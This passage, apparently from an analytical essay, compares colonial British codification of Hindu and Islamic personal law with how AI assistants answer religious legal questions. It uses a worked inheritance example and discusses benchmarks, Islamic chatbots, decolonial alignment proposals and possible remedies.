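None of these tests counted how often a model asks which school the user follows. Asking would probably help, because models give quite different advice when told about the user's religion. In Kadous and Olsen's test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 when the user did not mention their religion and 0.73 when the user said they were a practising Muslim. Without that information, models often leave religion out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) compared 27 models with survey responses and found that the models mentioned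 religion less often than people expected, especially on practical problems such as grief, marriage and addiction. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites research showing that models also give uneven advice about joining and leaving different religions.

Elmahjub and colleagues describe several safeguards that Muslim authorities have proposed. Scholars in Malaysia want a system to state which school it follows or to present several. Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organisation, forbids chatbots to issue fatwas. Saudi Arabia's "Fatwa Robot" answers only from fatwas that scholars have already approved. Its texts are therefore almost entirely fixed, but it connects the user to a scholar when a question goes beyond them.

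## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

The fullest comparison between AI and colonial rule concerns alignment, the training that gives a language model its values. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Varshney, an engineer at IBM, argues that companies act like colonial powers when they treat their own, mostly Western, ethics as right for everyone. He objects that they sell access to closed models that communities cannot retrain, assume that one set of principles suits every society, and write those principles as instructions. He points out that Hindus, by contrast, teach morality mainly through stories, and also through dance and ritual.

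Varshney's remedy draws on a Hindu distinction between duties that everyone shares, such as telling the truth, and vishesha-dharma, the duties that fit a particular person and situation. For example, a doctor who values the truth may still lie to a patient to spare him a shock. Varshney wants companies to release their models openly so that each community can train a small set of extra weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) on its own values. Another program would then choose which sets to apply to each question.

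Varshney does not discuss the colonial courts, but their history bears on his argument. Colebrooke's Digest left out the ritual and philosophy in the Sanskrit treatises and kept what looked like civil law, which fits his complaint about instructions. But the treatises were full of commands long before the British arrived, and many of the particular duties in them depended on caste and sex. Varshney concedes some of this. He calls the Manusmriti patriarchal, admits that critics would find his picture of Hinduism nostalgic, and notes that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments against Muslims. He also wrote that existing methods could not make one model behave differently in different settings. That is no longer true, since Kadous and Olsen changed a model's advice to Muslims with a page of instructions.

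Other writers compare AI with different parts of colonial history. Das and colleagues note that colonial and missionary encounters helped raise some Hindu texts above others in nationalist debate, and fear that AI could similarly reshape how Hindus see their own tradition. Gupta (2025), in *Preserving Hindu Ethos in the Age of AI*, likens AI to the English schooling that the British official Thomas Macaulay promoted in India.

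*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) distinguishes between a community imposing its moral standards on another and imposing its standards for what to believe. Comparisons between colonial law and AI tend to merge the two. The Privy Council imposed moral standards when it refused to count providing for one's family as charity. Judges who trusted Hamilton's mistranslated verb over the Arabic commentaries came closer to imposing standards for what to believe. An AI system could have one of these faults without the other.

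The history can also suggest that codification is useful. In *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı (2026) named their legal AI framework Mecellem after the Mecelle, the Ottoman code. They admire the code because it narrowed judges' discretion, and they think AI tools with different methods and assumptions now produce inconsistent results, as individual jurists once did. They work for an AI company and are describing its approach, but businesses that need to know whether a contract is valid have good reason to want consistency.

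### The steps side by side

| Step in British India | Counterpart in AI | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Officials chose a few texts | Developers choose training text or a collection to search | Close for assistants with a small fixed collection, partial for general models |
| Translators put the texts into English | Models learn mostly from English | Partial |
| Judges put abstract questions to scholars | Users leave out facts and the assistant does not ask | Close |
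| The government dismissed the scholars | Users stop consulting scholars | Partial |
| Courts repeated answers until they bound later judges | Models learn from AI-written text | Partial |
| Officials enforced the answers | An institution adopts an assistant's answers | Absent in ordinary use |
| People adapted to the courts | People adapt to the systems | Partial, with little evidence so far |

### Texts and translations

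The assistants with the smallest collections most resemble the British judge with his few English books. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) lists several that answer only from the Quran, and one from the Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates that uses a fixed official collection. A Quran-only assistant has the problem Hastings created when he told his courts to follow "the laws of the Koran". In the 2,400-rupee estate, the Quran sets the shares of the widow and daughter, but the Sunni rule that gives the remaining 900 rupees to the brother comes from a saying of the Prophet, which is outside the collection.

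General models learn from far more text than any pandit could read, but in very uneven proportions. Islamic Law Blog's *From Manuscripts to Digital Corpus* (2025) explains that Arabic digital libraries such as al-Maktaba al-Shamela are harder for AI tools to use than English legal databases, and that the main datasets are overwhelmingly in English. A model can therefore learn less from Arabic commentaries even if nobody decided that they matter less.

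Translation matters less than it did in the colonial courts, because a current model can show the Arabic or Sanskrit beside the English, and a reader who knows the language can check it. A user who knows only English still depends on the translation, as the Calcutta judges did in the pre-emption case. The model may also give him passages that do not exist. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which LLaMA 3 supported an answer about inheritance with an invented verse of the Quran.

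### A daughter asks about the estate

Suppose the dead man's daughter asks an assistant how to divide the 2,400 rupees among her mother, herself and her father's full brother. If the assistant assumes Sunni law, it will tell her that her uncle gets 900. But if her father was a Twelver Shia, that 900 goes to her instead. If he was a Hindu, or lived under a state code that divides property equally between spouse, children and parents, she and her mother get 1,200 each and her uncle gets nothing. Under the old Punjabi landowning custom, she would usually have received nothing.

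An assistant could ask which Sunni school the family follows and still miss all of this, because the four Sunni schools agree about this estate. It needs to ask about sect, where the family lives, and what kind of property the father left. In other families the school matters. If a man is survived only by his paternal grandfather and a full brother, Abu Hanifa gives the grandfather everything, while most jurists, including Abu Hanifa's two chief pupils, divide the estate equally between the grandfather and the brother.

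Tests of AI do little to encourage such questions. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,500 inheritance cases in Arabic. Each case lists the surviving relatives without naming a school, and the correct answer follows the majority of jurists. One commercial model scored about 90 per cent, while all the open-source models scored below 50. A model that asked about the family's sect would presumably have scored nothing, and one that followed Abu Hanifa on the grandfather would have lost marks. For the test with the invented verse, researchers used an AI model to turn fatwas into multiple-choice questions, then rephrased ambiguous ones so that each had a single meaning. Giving each question one correct answer is a sensible way to test arithmetic, but it removes part of a mufti's work, much as British judges did when they consulted a maulvi without giving him the circumstances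 of the case.

Inheritance law arguably suits computers. *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (2026) argues persuasively that formal calculation belongs to the Islamic tradition, pointing out that half of the ninth-century book that gave algebra its name solves legal problems, most importantly about inheritance. A program that divides 2,400 rupees correctly does the tradition no harm, but somebody has to choose the rules before the calculation begins. This part of the colonial pattern is also the easiest to avoid, because an assistant can ask the daughter for the missing facts.

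### Scholars losing their questioners

No government has abolished its muftis because of chatbots. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* allows AI to assist a mufti but not to take over his authority. A gradual decline in the number of scholars is more likely. Pandits had disappeared from many districts before the Act of 1864, apparently because judges had stopped needing them. If people stop taking questions to scholars, fewer students may train to answer them. Ahmad raises this concern but gives no figures. Some people who now ask a chatbot also had no scholar to ask before.

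### Repeated answers

AI-written text is now used to train new models. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) warns that this leads to "model collapse", in which each generation of models produces less varied text. But the 2024 experiments it cites, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, are more reassuring than this warning. Models deteriorated when AI-written text replaced the original human text, but largely avoided this when developers kept the human text and added AI-written text to it.

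The inheritance cases show how a single opinion could spread without any general collapse. Bouchekif and colleagues intend 12,000 of them for training. An online calculator worked out the shares, two experts added explanations, and Google's Gemini rewrote these in a uniform style. Where jurists differ, a model trained on the cases may repeat the opinion the calculator follows without disclosing the disagreement. Macnaghten's textbook similarly gave judges one rule where jurists had differed. But other developers can ignore the dataset, unlike district judges, who had to follow the Privy Council.

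### The missing bailiff

The comparison fails most clearly on enforcement. A British court could send officials to take a widow's land. If an assistant wrongly tells the daughter that her uncle gets 900 rupees, he gets the money only if the family accepts the answer or a court agrees with it. In this respect the assistant is more like a mufti answering letters than like a judge. But people who wrote to Kifayatullah knew who he was and where he had trained, and other scholars could challenge him by name.

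This would change if a court, bank or land registry relied on an assistant to decide who inherits. A clerk who copied its answer into a register would give that answer a force it lacks in a private conversation. Gupta believes AI already influences lawmaking, because legislators and their staff use it to research Hinduism. He says such bias informed SB-403, a Californian bill against caste discrimination, but he gives no evidence that anyone used AI to write it. The bill's sponsor introduced it in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and the governor vetoed it that year.

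### Writing for the machine

The Memons of Bombay learned from the courts to call their property "self-acquired". No comparable evidence yet shows that people have changed their religious practice because of AI, though some expect it. One of the Bangladeshi Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed was troubled by an AI image of Rama with very white skin, because the Ramayana describes Rama as dark. The interviewee feared that people who rarely read scripture would come to accept such pictures as authentic.

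Gupta's advice is a form of adaptation. He urges Hindus to publish accessible material that AI systems "will inevitably ingest", and to digitise scriptures, oral traditions and customs. Roy likewise argued from Manu partly because British officials gave weight to texts. If communities compete to influence AI models this way, a movement with money and good writers will probably have more influence than a village whose customs nobody has recorded.

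### What the daughter can do that a litigant could not

An AI system on its own is unlikely to freeze a rule as the courts did, because its answers have no authority behind them and users have many ways around them. A family that lost its endowment in 1894 could not appeal beyond the Privy Council, but the daughter can tell the assistant that her father was Shia, try another system, or ask a mufti or a lawyer. She can also compare the Sunni and Shia shares in seconds. Companies replace their models often, while wives were still losing cases under the 1886 ruling on dower decades later.

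Her uncle can also keep asking until he finds an answer he likes. And asking another system helps only if it has learned something different. *Insidious by Design* (2026) reports that none of the several models asked about African development mentioned the historian Walter Rodney's 1972 theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. That is a different subject, but models could also leave out a minor school of law if every developer trains on much the same text. Ma and Valton noted in 2023 that only large companies and rich states could afford to build the leading models.

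A small bias matters more at scale. If a million families asked about an estate like this one and a tenth of them were Twelver Shia, an assistant that always assumed Sunni law would mislead 100,000 families. Each could have corrected the assumption in one sentence, but many would not know that they needed to.

Because AI models are frequently replaced, their answers are less permanent than a precedent, but they are also harder to criticise. Syed Mahmood could challenge the pre-emption ruling because the Calcutta judges had published their reasons. When a new model gives a different answer from the old one, users usually cannot find out why. Ahmad lists two Islamic chatbots, Maarifa AI and IslamicGPT, that disclose nothing about their sources. He adds that an invented ruling, a weak report about the Prophet and a respected but disputed opinion may all look equally authoritative to the user.

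The owner of a service can also remove the choice it offers. In *Islamic law as “code”* (The Immanent Frame), Iza Hussin recounts that visitors to IslamOnline.net could once put a question to any of more than a hundred authorities, from official bodies in Egypt to individual scholars in India. In 2010 its board, with the Qatari government's support, shut the site down and dismissed its staff. The site later came back without the fatwa section. The former staff started a new site with much of the old material, but it never became as popular.

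### Remedies with a history

Ahmad recommends boards of Islamic jurists, reviews of each new version of a model, and a way for scholars to correct errors. British courts kept scholars as advisers for 92 years, but judges framed the questions and needed the scholars less once Macnaghten had published their opinions. Ahmad's table describes one chatbot, Salam.chat, as using a "scholar-trained dataset". A company that owns such a dataset might also decide it no longer needs the scholars. A board would do better if it could read users' full questions, with their consent, and publish its objections when the company overruled it.

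Varshney's sets of community values would bring into AI systems the local practice that scripture alone leaves out. But someone has to say what a community's values are. Revenue officers in the Punjab asked landowning men, who told them that daughters did not inherit. Varshney's design lets people revise the recorded values, while the Punjab records allowed little revision. Developers should also list cases that contradict their informants, as Kennaway did, and ask the people whom a custom disadvantages.

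A tradition's own members could also take charge of its AI systems. *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (The National, 2025) proposes an AI Fatwa Council and suggests that Gulf states have the money and computing power to build systems on Islamic values. Insiders can do more than preserve old rules. *The Forgotten Legal Scholars of Colonial India and Mandatory Palestine* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) describes local scholars who used English legal theory, saw where it did not fit, and argued that Hindu and Jewish law already contained ideas like constitutional government and individual rights.

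But choosing insiders does not settle which of them to follow, as the Ottomans found when their chief mufti objected to Cevdet's code. Hindus now disagree about how AI should describe caste. Gupta complains that students get a one-dimensional account of Hindu oppression. The Bangladeshi man who got a "textbook answer" about caste had the opposite complaint. Both complaints may be accurate, but changing the model to satisfy one person would probably make it worse for the other.

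**Allowing amendment.** Indian Muslims waited nineteen years for the Act that reversed the Privy Council's ruling on family endowments, while a developer can change an assistant's instructions in an afternoon. But Jinnah held a seat reserved for Muslims in a legislature, and a chatbot's users have no representative at the company. The Ottoman sultan could also change which jurist judges followed, but this power did little good while he left it unused. Bin Jubayr's proposal for a Saudi code that judges could help to revise might suit AI better. A developer could publish disputed answers, let outsiders challenge them, and record the reasons for each change.

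**Stating the tradition.** *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) recommends that a scriptural assistant first state which tradition and commentaries it is using. Labels can change the traditions they describe, as Colebrooke's map of two Hindu schools became more accurate when judges applied it. A label should therefore be narrow and name the books behind the answer, not just call it "the Muslim view". In the daughter's case, even the words "this assumes Sunni law" would let a Shia family see that the 900 rupees might not be her uncle's. This is probably the easiest of these remedies to adopt, and it does not require anyone to decide which tradition is right.

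### If the history is wrong

Historians disagree about whether colonial law froze the traditions, so a warning about AI that assumes it did relies on a disputed claim. According to Agisheva's introduction to a special issue on Islamic law in the modern period, one side portrays the sharia as a victim of modernity and its scholars as powerless. The work of Lhost and Siddiqui on Muslims who kept using and shaping their law suggests that this view goes too far. If they are right, believers who use AI will probably also argue with it, correct it and adapt it to their own purposes.

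The causes are also disputed. *Where Did British India's Personal Law Come From*, an extract in The Wire from a recent history, treats personal law as the Indian form of a general nineteenth-century theory that separated the law of family status from the law of the market. On that view, the courts' reliance on translated books explains less than it seems to, and AI systems that rely on texts need not have similar effects.

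These disputes weaken broad predictions about what AI will do to Hinduism or Islam, but they matter much less to claims about particular mistakes. Hamilton's translation misled readers whether or not Islamic law as a whole became rigid, and a question about a gift can still get the wrong answer if it leaves out the son's age.

### When the living custom is unjust

A tradition can change for the worse, though many critics of the colonial courts, and of AI, assume that it is better off when it can change. The men of Gurdaspur excluded daughters more completely in 1913 than in 1865, and crowds in Bengal supported widow-burning while Roy opposed it with old texts. The particular duties Varshney describes carry the same risk, because a rule that depends on a person's station can also keep her in it. He quotes a writer who believes that Hindus can now separate caste and gender from their religion.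 Perhaps they can, but they need a standard other than the tradition's present practice to decide what to drop.

An assistant that adapted perfectly to a landowning family's custom would tell the daughter that her father's land belongs to her uncle. Das and colleagues suggest a better approach to oppressive practices: describe how people live with and dispute them, as well as what the scriptures say. For a Sunni family, the assistant could explain the custom, tell the daughter that Islamic law would give her half, and warn her that the law of her state may differ from both. She would then know that she may have a claim and what to ask a lawyer.
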